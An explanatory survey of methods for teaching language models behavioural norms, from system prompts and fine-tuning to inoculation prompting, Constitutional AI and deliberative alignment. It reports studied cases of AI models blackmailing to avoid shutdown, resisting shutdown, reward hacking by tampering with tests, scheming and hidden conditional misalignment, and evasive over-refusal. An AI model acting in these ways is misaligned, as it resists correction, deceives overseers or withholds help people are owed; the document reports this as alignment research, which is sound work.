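These models date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly sorted text into categories, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current chatbot would reframe. But a similar size threshold appeared in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a 2026 paper that put arbitrary rules in prompts, such as classifying a medical note as urgent whenever it contains the word "saffron". Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules 85% to 96% of the time. Some of the remaining errors clustered on rules that required two code words together. A careful reframing norm also has two conditions, that the user is upset and that another explanation is plausible.

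Larger models can also fail to apply a rule they have been given. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to scan from left to right until it found a counterexample. The instruction helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested three models on poker decisions and found that putting the decision rule in the prompt did not reliably make any of them follow it more often.

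### What a persona brings with it

The norms in a persona aren't separate, so a researcher can't remove them one by one. Luz de Araujo calls personas "dense and vague specifications" because a few words imply many expectations without stating any of them. For example, a "helpful assistant" asked for feedback on an essay might offer either frank criticism or polite praise.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), Luz de Araujo and Roth gave seven models 162 personas, including occupations, religions and political figures, and tested their knowledge, social biases, attitudes and refusals. Even a trivial rewording can change a model's output, so they used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. The personas produced more varied behavior than the control paraphrases for every model and dataset.

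Some of the changes make sense, such as GPT-3.5 rating tweets as much less offensive when it played a comedian than in other roles. Others would be hard to foresee from the prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions differed by 39 percentage points between its best and worst personas. One Gemma model refused 29% of requests as a "black person" and 3% as an "african-american person". GPT-4's accuracy varied the least, with a gap of under 5 points, so stronger models may be less erratic. But Chi and colleagues measured shifts in GPT-5.6, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

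A persona may not supply the skill it names. Law and technology personas did better on questions in their own fields than on others, but on average they ranked below the model with no persona. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, 2023) tested a different list of 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no overall improvement. Later work in Luz de Araujo's dissertation found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, could lower performance even in the largest models tested. Stating the intended behavior alongside the persona reduced the drop in performance, but only in the largest models. A developer who wants a wise counselor that reframes should probably state that norm in the prompt as well.

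### Long conversations

As a conversation continues, the model receives a growing history along with the system prompt. Its response at turn t is

rₜ = f(s, hₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where h is the conversation so far and u the latest message. The system prompt s stays the same length while h may grow to tens of thousands of tokens.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, studied the effect of long dialogues on personas. They gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions at each point.

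The models stayed in character less and less, especially when users wanted practical help such as recipes or travel plans. They drifted back toward their behavior without a persona, and by the end 41% fewer word patterns distinguished their responses with a persona from those without one. The personas had at first made models more willing to answer harmful requests, but refusals later rose toward the usual level. Larger models also drifted, but less.

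The researchers suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the persona's influence. They give the example of a Socratic tutor, which should ask questions but gradually starts explaining the answers. A wise counselor might likewise start giving ordinary advice. Few users would see the full effect, since these dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real conversations.

Models also follow explicit rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models over 50 turns on instructions about form and style, given in the user's messages rather than the system prompt. With a single instruction, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three instructions at the start and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash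 Lite, lost no more than 12% with a single instruction.

When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. This suggests that the models struggled more with how far back an instruction was than with the length of the conversation. Kutomanov cites an earlier study in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points. A developer could likewise repeat the reframing norm before every response. But by the twentieth turn, the woman may have accepted that her manager was nervous, and a model that followed the norm perfectly would still offer her another explanation.

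### Long prompts

A real system prompt contains many norms besides the one on reframing. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as required and forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No other model exceeded 2% with 80 rules.

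Part of this decline is arithmetic. A model that followed each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in only 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, of its essays. The rate of perfect responses therefore makes any one norm look more at risk than it is. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), a model given eight constraints met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If the failures had been independent, it would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the responses.

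Compliance with a single norm can also fall sharply when others are added to the prompt. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit in code 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5's rate fell from 97% to 2%. Yet Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 word-replacement rules with 95% accuracy, so the number of rules matters less than what they require.

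Even the position of the rules affects adherence, and the effect varies by model. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt into the user's message without changing their wording, adherence rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash.

### Norms about manner

Most of these tests rely on rules that a program can check, but a person or another model has to judge a reframing cue. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examines a case closer to the running example, a GPT-4o chatbot that guided people through four days of reflection on their careers. Two human coders labeled part of the conversations, and language models, checked against those labels, coded all 17,930 turns.

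The chatbot followed easily checked rules, such as a cap on the length of its replies. But it praised people in half of its turns, although its prompt told it not to flatter them. The prompt also told it to challenge people gently, which it almost never did. It ignored rules about manner under both of the trial's system prompts, so one badly worded prompt is unlikely to be the cause. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But suggesting to someone that her manager may not despise her is a gentle challenge, so a developer should not assume that a prompted model will do it.

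People who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans than people who answered nearly the same questions on a form. The chatbot's flattery clearly breached the prompt but had no measurable link to any outcome. People had more doubts when the chatbot pressed them to decide more often, although the pressure may not have caused the doubts. Checking only for compliance with the prompt would have drawn attention to the flattery and missed the pressure to decide, which seems to have mattered.

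Nepal and colleagues advise developers to write rules they can verify from transcripts, and then to verify them. One such rule would require a reframing to include a detail from the user's message. A model could still satisfy it by telling every user who complains about work, "Maybe your manager was just having a bad day."

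## Training on examples of the norm

A developer can train the model on responses that follow the norm instead of stating the norm in the prompt. After enough examples, the model offers reframing cues without instruction, so the behavior doesn't depend on a system prompt, which can lose influence over a long conversation. But the model has to infer from the examples what counts as a cue and when to offer one.

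### Imitating and comparing responses

Supervised fine-tuning makes each example response yᵢ more probable after its message xᵢ, by minimizing

L = −(1/n) Σ log p′(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where n is the number of pairs and p′ gives probabilities under the new weights. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so every token has a term and nothing singles out the reframing cue. If all the example responses open with "That must have stung" and run to three sentences, the model learns the opening and the length along with the cue.

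Preference optimization uses two responses to the same message, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. For the woman whose manager rewrote her report, y⁺ could be the response about the manager's nerves and y⁻ the one about setbacks and growth. In direct preference optimization, a widely used version, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β [log(p′(y⁺|x) / p(y⁺|x)) − log(p′(y⁻|x) / p(y⁻|x))]),

where p is the model before training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the new model may drift from the old one. The loss shrinks as training raises the better response relative to the worse one.

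Both responses begin with the same sentence, so its terms cancel in the subtraction and the model learns only from the part where the responses differ, which here is the reframe. This works only if the pairs are well matched. If the better response is always the longer one, the model may just learn to write longer responses.

### Distilling a prompt into the weights

People can write the examples, but a developer can also get them from a prompted model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes this method, context distillation, as a way to free the space that a long prompt takes up. For the reframing norm, it has four steps:

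1. Collect a set of user messages.
2. Put the system prompt "Include one reframing cue" before each message and sample a response.
3. Delete the system prompt, keeping the message and the response.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that response to the message alone.

The prompted model is the teacher and the unprompted one is the student. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), they start with the same weights and differ only in the text they receive.

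The student should end up with the teacher's probabilities for every possible response. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the loss as an average over inputs, which for n messages is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(p(y|s,xᵢ) ‖ p′(y|xᵢ)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p(y|s,x) ‖ p′(y|x)) = Σ_y p(y|s,x) · log[p(y|s,x) / p′(y|x)].

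Suppose every response either gives another explanation or asks a question. The prompted model gives another explanation 80% of the time, and the unprompted model does so 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It falls to zero when the unprompted model also gives another explanation 80% of the time.

Real responses are too varied for anyone to compute this sum, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, developers train on outputs from the teacher instead. To see why sampling works, we can split the divergence into two parts:

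KL = Σ_y p(y|s,x) log p(y|s,x) − Σ_y p(y|s,x) log p′(y|x).

Training cannot change the first part, because it depends only on the teacher. The second part, including its minus sign, is the average of −log p′(y|x) over responses sampled from the teacher. This is the same supervised loss as before, so context distillation amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's prompted responses.

If the loss reached zero, the prompted model and the trained model would respond to every xᵢ with the same probabilities, so they would comply with any specification equally often on those messages. But the loss is computed only on those messages. Suppose every training conversation concerns distress, and a user then asks why a Python loop never ends. One model with zero loss might only answer the question, while another might add that an endless loop is a chance to slow down. Both responses are consistent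 with the training data, so the outcome depends on the original weights, the details of training and how closely the coding question resembles the training messages.

The developer could add coding questions to the training set, but the student would then copy how the prompted model answers them. If a prompt containing only the rule makes that model reframe a bug, the student learns to reframe bugs. To prevent this, the developer would have to improve the prompt first or replace those responses with plain answers.

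### How close the match gets in practice

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled system prompts that other researchers had optimized for particular tasks. On medical multiple-choice questions, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters scored 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it. After ordinary context distillation, it scored 71.0% without the prompt. An exact copy of the prompted model would have scored 66.4%, so the training did more than move the prompt into the weights. Higher accuracy is welcome on a medical test, but if training on a norm about manner also had a stronger effect than the prompt, the model could include cues in conversations where the prompted model would have left them out.

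Their own method raised the score to 76.3%. The student writes the responses, and training corrects them using the teacher's probabilities. The method also reverses the divergence to KL(p′ ‖ p), which matters only when the student doesn't match the teacher perfectly. The original order heavily penalizes a student for missing any kind of response that the teacher gives, so the student spreads its probability widely. The reversed order penalizes responses that the teacher finds unlikely, so the student can settle on one common kind. If the prompted model supplies an explanation half the time and asks a question half the time, a student trained in the reversed order might always supply the explanation, and so follow a narrower norm than its teacher.

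The loss also doesn't cover what the trained model does if the prompt is restored. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, restored the original prompt or hint after distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks. Accuracy fell in eight of them, and the model often got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the prompt. Adding a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the model's outputs with and without the prompt made such reversals 7.2 percentage points less common on average. A developer who trains the reframing norm into a model and keeps the sentence in the system prompt as a precaution may therefore get behavior that neither method produces alone.

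### Behavior the examples leave open

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found real cases of the coding-question problem. Developers assemble training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behavior, but a batch usually doesn't show where that behavior should stop. Models then pick up unintended cues about when to use it. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes answered a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as if the message were a riddle. Given code whose comments expressed distress, Gemini 3 kept analyzing the code and called the comments distracting. These models are about a year old, but a more capable model does not fix the problem by itself, because the cause is how developers build datasets.

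The researchers could trace causes in Tülu 3, an open model, because its developers released all its training data. About 250 examples trained it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It made this kind of mistake less often when the researchers retrained it either without the false-claim examples or with added questions about true inventions. In all these runs, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

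A reframing dataset could go wrong in the same way if the gloomy explanation is mistaken in every example. It therefore also needs an example of a woman whose manager really has said she is useless, with a response that takes this seriously.

Users will send messages that vary in how closely they resemble the training examples. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The training changed their stated views less as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected their results on a separate gender bias task. A developer therefore can't assume that training on one topic will leave unrelated topics unaffected.

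### The hate speech experiments

An older experiment with a small model shows what can happen when developers train on written norms. HateCheck is a suite of test cases for programs that detect hate speech. Each case tests a narrow norm, such as the norm that quoting hate speech to condemn it is not hateful. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to detect hate speech, and then trained it further on some of these cases. They tested it on norms they had kept out of training, a method called cross-specification analysis.

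Accuracy exceeded 99% on new cases for the trained norms, but the model became worse at ordinary hate speech detection. Its F1 score, which combines how much hate speech a model catches with how often its flags are correct, fell from 69.70 to 63.53 on one standard test set and from 71.73 to 66.16 on another.

The model learned something beyond the trained norms. According to Luz de Araujo, accuracy rose by about 10 points on held-out individual norms and about 25 points on held-out identity groups. For whole classes of norms left out of training, such as everything about negation, the dissertation reports no significant change, and the original paper's abstract reports a decrease.

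Some of the damage came from an unintended pattern in the training data. HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, a trick for getting past filters. After training, the model flagged a harmless plea for a scholarship because its letters were spaced the same way. A reframing dataset might have a similar flaw. If all the upset users write in lowercase and all the calm ones use capitals, the model could learn to reframe any message in lowercase.

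In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning* (2023), the same researchers looked for a remedy, using the other three tasks from their study of norms in prompts. The best method trained the model first on ordinary task data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases for the norms. This preserved accuracy on sentiment, raised it on paraphrases and limited the loss on reading questions to about one point. Performance on norms and whole classes of norms kept out of training also improved for sentiment and paraphrases, and did not get significantly worse for reading. Standard techniques against overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, helped less.

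Mixing did not solve every problem. Some norms required only that a prediction stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping one person's name for another. A model can satisfy all of these norms by giving the same answer to every input, and models trained on them did so. Similarly, if a developer trains a chatbot so that its reframe does not depend on whether the manager is a man or a woman, the chatbot could satisfy the norm by telling every user that setbacks are opportunities.

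These models assigned labels and did not write replies, so we can infer little about a chatbot from the size of the losses. The remedy is easier to transfer. For the reframing norm, the second stage would mix conversations about distress with questions about coding, recipes and train times, all answered without a cue. Those added examples would show the model where the norm stops applying, which the distress conversations do not.

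Mixing can also hide a behavior instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question specified the maritime industry. Similarly, a developer who tests a reframing model on coding questions might find no cues, yet miss that a question about database managers triggers them because it contains the word "manager".

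### How the surrounding text changes the lesson

The same training responses can teach a model different things depending on the text before them. The clearest evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. When the users in the training data instead asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, training on the same code did not make models misbehave on ordinary questions.

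Inoculation prompting turns this into a method. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removes it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. It answered in Spanish with normal capitalization when the instruction was about capitals instead.

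The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so leaves less for training to change. The loss is consistent with this, because training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the token's probability. If a Spanish word has probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, that factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

This makes inoculation prompting almost the reverse of context distillation. Suppose a prompted model has written 1,000 good reframes. If the developer deletes "Include one reframing cue" from the prompt before training, the model learns to reframe by default. If the developer leaves the sentence in, the model already gives those responses high probability and has little to learn. The loss, measured by the divergence, is zero before training starts. When the sentence is later removed, the model may reframe no more than it did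 originally, even though the norm and all 1,000 responses are the same as in the first case.

If the responses in a reframing dataset contain good reframes but also flatter the user, a developer could add "You flatter every user" to the training prompt, using inoculation to discourage the model from learning the flattery. In a similar test, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained a small model on conversations in which users were always right about a math problem and the model praised them. Telling the model during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

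Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there. The misalignment came from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, such as by tampering with the tests that grade its code. With inoculation prompting, developers can state in the training prompt that reward hacking is allowed on the task. A model that cheats is then following instructions, so training does not teach it that it is a cheat.

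### The conditional-learning objection

Critics object that when every training example contains the same prompt, the model may learn to show the trait only when that prompt is present. A test without the prompt would then miss a trait the model still has. The same could happen to the traits the developer wants, since they also appear only alongside the prompt. In the Spanish experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it worse at learning to use capitals, although a smaller Qwen model showed no such loss.

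Dubiński and colleagues found strong evidence of hidden traits. They used a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a message has a certain format, and inoculated with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name in 31% of responses to such messages. With inoculation, the rate fell close to zero in most training runs when there was no system prompt, but restoring the training prompt raised it to nearly 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and the trait returned only under very similar prompts.

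The researchers also tested conditions nearer to Anthropic's, where models train on their own responses and the training data include their reasoning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time when shown the original training prompt, compared with about 22% after training on another model's wrong answers. Including reasoning also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

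Later work suggests that these conditions depend more on the model's internal processing than on the meaning of the prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented token, and prompts that negated the token often still brought out the bad behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal state that a new prompt produces with the state during inoculated training. Similarity between these states predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording, but the study covered only two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models and did not show that similar states cause the trait to return.

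Defenders of inoculation can answer that the content of the instruction matters too. If any fixed sentence were enough, an irrelevant one should work equally well. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse than instructions that described the unwanted behavior. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely followed a successful prompt but didn't mention insecure code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. So conditioning on an arbitrary sentence is not the whole explanation, though these results don't show that the unwanted trait is gone.

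Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, accept much of the objection and change the method. They put varied, ordinary prompts before a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. All other examples get the inoculation prompt. In the main version, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of training. In all six combinations of model and trait, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than it did with ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait.

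The model still learns a condition, and an explicit request still brings out the unwanted trait. The clean examples only move that condition closer to the one the developer wants. They must be clean, because the unwanted trait spread much more when the researchers let flawed examples into that group. For the reframing dataset, this means someone must find at least a few good reframes without flattery and show them under many different prompts.

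### Behaviors that come as a pair

Even a clean dataset can have side effects if the model has already learned to associate one behavior with another. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such associations on purpose in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on 1,000 invented documents about a fictional character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having friends. After this training, the models showed neither behavior.

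The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only one of the two behaviors, such as the rubber-duck style. Across three characters and both models, the other behavior also appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared in models that had not been given the documents before the same fine-tuning.

Prompting had a similar effect. The researchers took a model that had read the documents and instructed it to show the first behavior. The second behavior then appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, depending on the character. The same prompts never produced it in a model that had not read the documents. Switching from training to prompting would therefore not have avoided the side effect, which came from what the model had learned earlier.

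Couplings can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style, but after training on the style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of the relevant responses.

Fine-tuning on a different behavior, such as explaining science like an ordinary teacher, produced the coupled behavior in at most 10% of responses. But for one character, the researchers had specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree, so the documents may have taught the models some of this selectivity directly.

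The characters are artificial, and the researchers leave open whether ordinary training data create equally strong couplings. Reframing could plausibly be coupled with advice to forgive, because self-help writing often offers another view of a situation and then urges the reader to forgive whoever caused it. A model that has absorbed this pattern might start recommending forgiveness after training on reframes that never mention it, and a prompt asking for reframes might have the same effect. Forgiveness would be dangerous advice for the user whose partner hit her.

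Hahm and colleagues prevented the second behavior by first training the model to make it less likely. Its rate then stayed at 0% for all three characters, while the first behavior still developed normally. But this worked only because they already knew which behavior to suppress. A developer training on reframes would look for the advice about forgiveness only if they already suspected it, and nothing in the reframing examples would point to it.

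## Training on principles and reasons

A model trained on a thousand examples of good reframing can only infer when to stop reframing if no written norm accompanies them. A developer can write that norm and use it in training. Some methods use the written norm only to produce training data and then discard it. Others keep it in the data, either in the model's reasoning or in documents that resemble ordinary web pages.

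### Constitutional AI

Anthropic used human judgments to train its early assistants to avoid harm. This kind of training usually takes tens of thousands of judgments, too many for anyone to summarize. Anthropic's raters also rewarded evasive answers, so the assistants dodged sensitive questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judgments about harm with short written principles, 16 for each of two stages, and kept human judgments only for helpfulness.

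The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify ways the response is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy. Next, they instruct it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the new response advises against hacking. The two instructions make up one principle. The researchers repeat the cycle to get four revisions per request, choosing a principle at random each time.

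They then fine-tune a model on the requests paired with their revised responses, leaving out the instructions and critiques. The principle therefore shapes the responses without appearing in the training text, like the deleted prompt in context distillation.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful request. A separate model receives the conversation, both responses and one principle, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. If it gives the two options probabilities p_A and p_B, the label for response A is

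p_A / (p_A + p_B).

A preference model learns from these labels to score single responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The principle influences this process only through the question used to choose the better response.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgments of harm. The critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, and large models produced about equally harmless revisions without them. But the training data didn't include the critiques, so we can't infer from this what happens when a model trains on reasons.

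With too much training, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to harmful requests. These phrases closely resemble the line about setbacks and growth, and the models probably learned them because they scored well whatever the request. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help. They were adjusting the text to suit the training method, much as Anthropic later worded parts of its constitution for their likely effect on a model.

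### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI, the model has to work out the rules from the responses and scores they produced. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this as reverse engineering and proposes teaching the text directly. OpenAI used the method on its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
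2. Put the relevant part of the safety specification in the system prompt, and have the model write its reasoning and a response to each request. A judge model that can see the specification filters the results.
3. Delete the system prompt, and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the response.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge model that can see the specification to score responses.

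The specification is used in the second and fourth steps, and the reasoning still refers to it after it is deleted in the third. The trained model can then recall a policy that isn't in its prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to keep the police from tracing payments to a porn site. The model decodes the message, recalls that it should not help people evade the police, and refuses.

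For the reframing norm, the reasoning in a training example might be: "I should offer another explanation when someone has settled on the most painful one. She takes the rewrite as proof that she is useless, but nothing she describes shows that." For the question about trains, it might be "Nobody is upset here, so this doesn't apply." Ordinary fine-tuning could also include the train question, but the model would have to infer why the response contains no cue.

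OpenAI found that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. According to a summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers later used the method to teach o3 and o4-mini not to lie, falsify work or hide rule-breaking. Such behavior fell sharply but did not disappear, and later training for capabilities undid some of the improvement. The models' awareness of their situation probably explains part of the drop, so the results may overstate how much the rules changed their behavior.

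### Good conduct with and without reasons

The most detailed comparison of data for teaching principles is in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026). Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and the researchers wanted to stop this. They measured the behavior with "honeypots", scenarios in which a model has a goal and sees an unethical way to reach it. Three honeypots gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

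They concluded that the safety training had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In unfamiliar scenarios, the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

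The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on similar scenarios. They generated about 10,000 transcripts and kept only those in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these reduced the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt. In the most effective version, they told the model to weigh the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often discussed the ethics of its choice. These discussions were in text that a user can read, since the researchers had turned off the model's hidden thinking. After training on the new set, the misbehavior rate fell to about 3%.

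In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, but an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

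| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

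The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, even though the assistant in it never has to resist temptation itself. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated check for misbehavior.

Anthropic's released models show why the broader check matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same kind of test. But in situations far from Sonnet 4.5's training data, Sonnet misbehaved much more often than Opus. The two models also differ in size and other training, so the choice of data may explain only part of the gap.

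The researchers then tested the steps they had used to make the advice data. For each conversation, Claude first wrote a response with a relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in its system prompt. A new copy of Claude, given the conversation and the section, then rewrote the response to fit the section better. Without the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate rose from about 1% to 19%. Skipping a separate step that improved the users' messages raised it only to 2%.

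Both versions of the data therefore came from responses written with the constitution in the prompt. The original responses barely helped as training data, but revising them against the constitution made them highly effective. The researchers expect newer models to do both steps at once, so the size of this effect may be specific to Sonnet 4.

They also found that training on highly aligned responses reduced misbehavior further when the training included a prompt instructing the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the prompt makes the trained behavior less likely rather than more likely.

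### Whether the reasons themselves help

The transcripts with ethical reasoning could have worked better because of something other than that reasoning. The researchers describe them as of higher quality overall, and they may also have differed in length or tone. An experiment with small models controls for some of these differences. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to put its final answers to math questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts.

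After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these questions. It boxed 94.5% when each training response began with a sentence saying that it always boxes its final answer. When the researchers replaced that sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems," the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, and they have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates as low as 21.5%, so the content mattered, but without this control a developer would have attributed the entire improvement to the stated policy.

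That sentence is a rule without a reason. The researchers wanted the model to apply it everywhere, but a developer would not want the model to apply reframing everywhere.

Another of their experiments is closer to an explained norm. They trained a similar model on advice about food, pets and pest control that gave weight to animal suffering. A comparison set kept the recommendations but mostly replaced the concern for animals with practical reasons. The model trained on the explicit concern expressed more of it on new questions where animals mattered, but answered coding and science questions normally. The reason seems to have helped the model apply the behavior where it was relevant. But removing the concern also removed much of the discussion of animals, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of mentioning animals.

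Reasons can also strengthen behavior that developers don't want. In a third experiment, the researchers trained models to argue against being shut down. Training on responses with the most explicit reasons for staying in operation produced the strongest resistance to shutdown in new scenarios. One model, playing a university help desk assistant, repeatedly recommended that the university keep it running, although the user kept asking only for a short note about an incident.

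### Teaching the constitution through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the principles without showing a model following them in a chat. They had Claude write documents like those found on the web, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. Many discussed the constitution, and some criticized it. The researchers trained a base model on these documents, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats so it could hold a conversation.

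They added fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, such as how an AI handles criticism or sets boundaries. Many involved ordinary difficult conversations, and they were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test and start from a different baseline, so they don't show whether documents work better or worse than the advice data.

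To compare formats, the researchers turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents learned more about the constitution and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. On open-ended questions about values, they did only slightly better.

The researchers suggest that models learn most of their facts from documents before they learn to chat, and that chats mainly teach them how to use what they know. A model trained on chats about an unfamiliar constitution might learn that its contents are true, but it might also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

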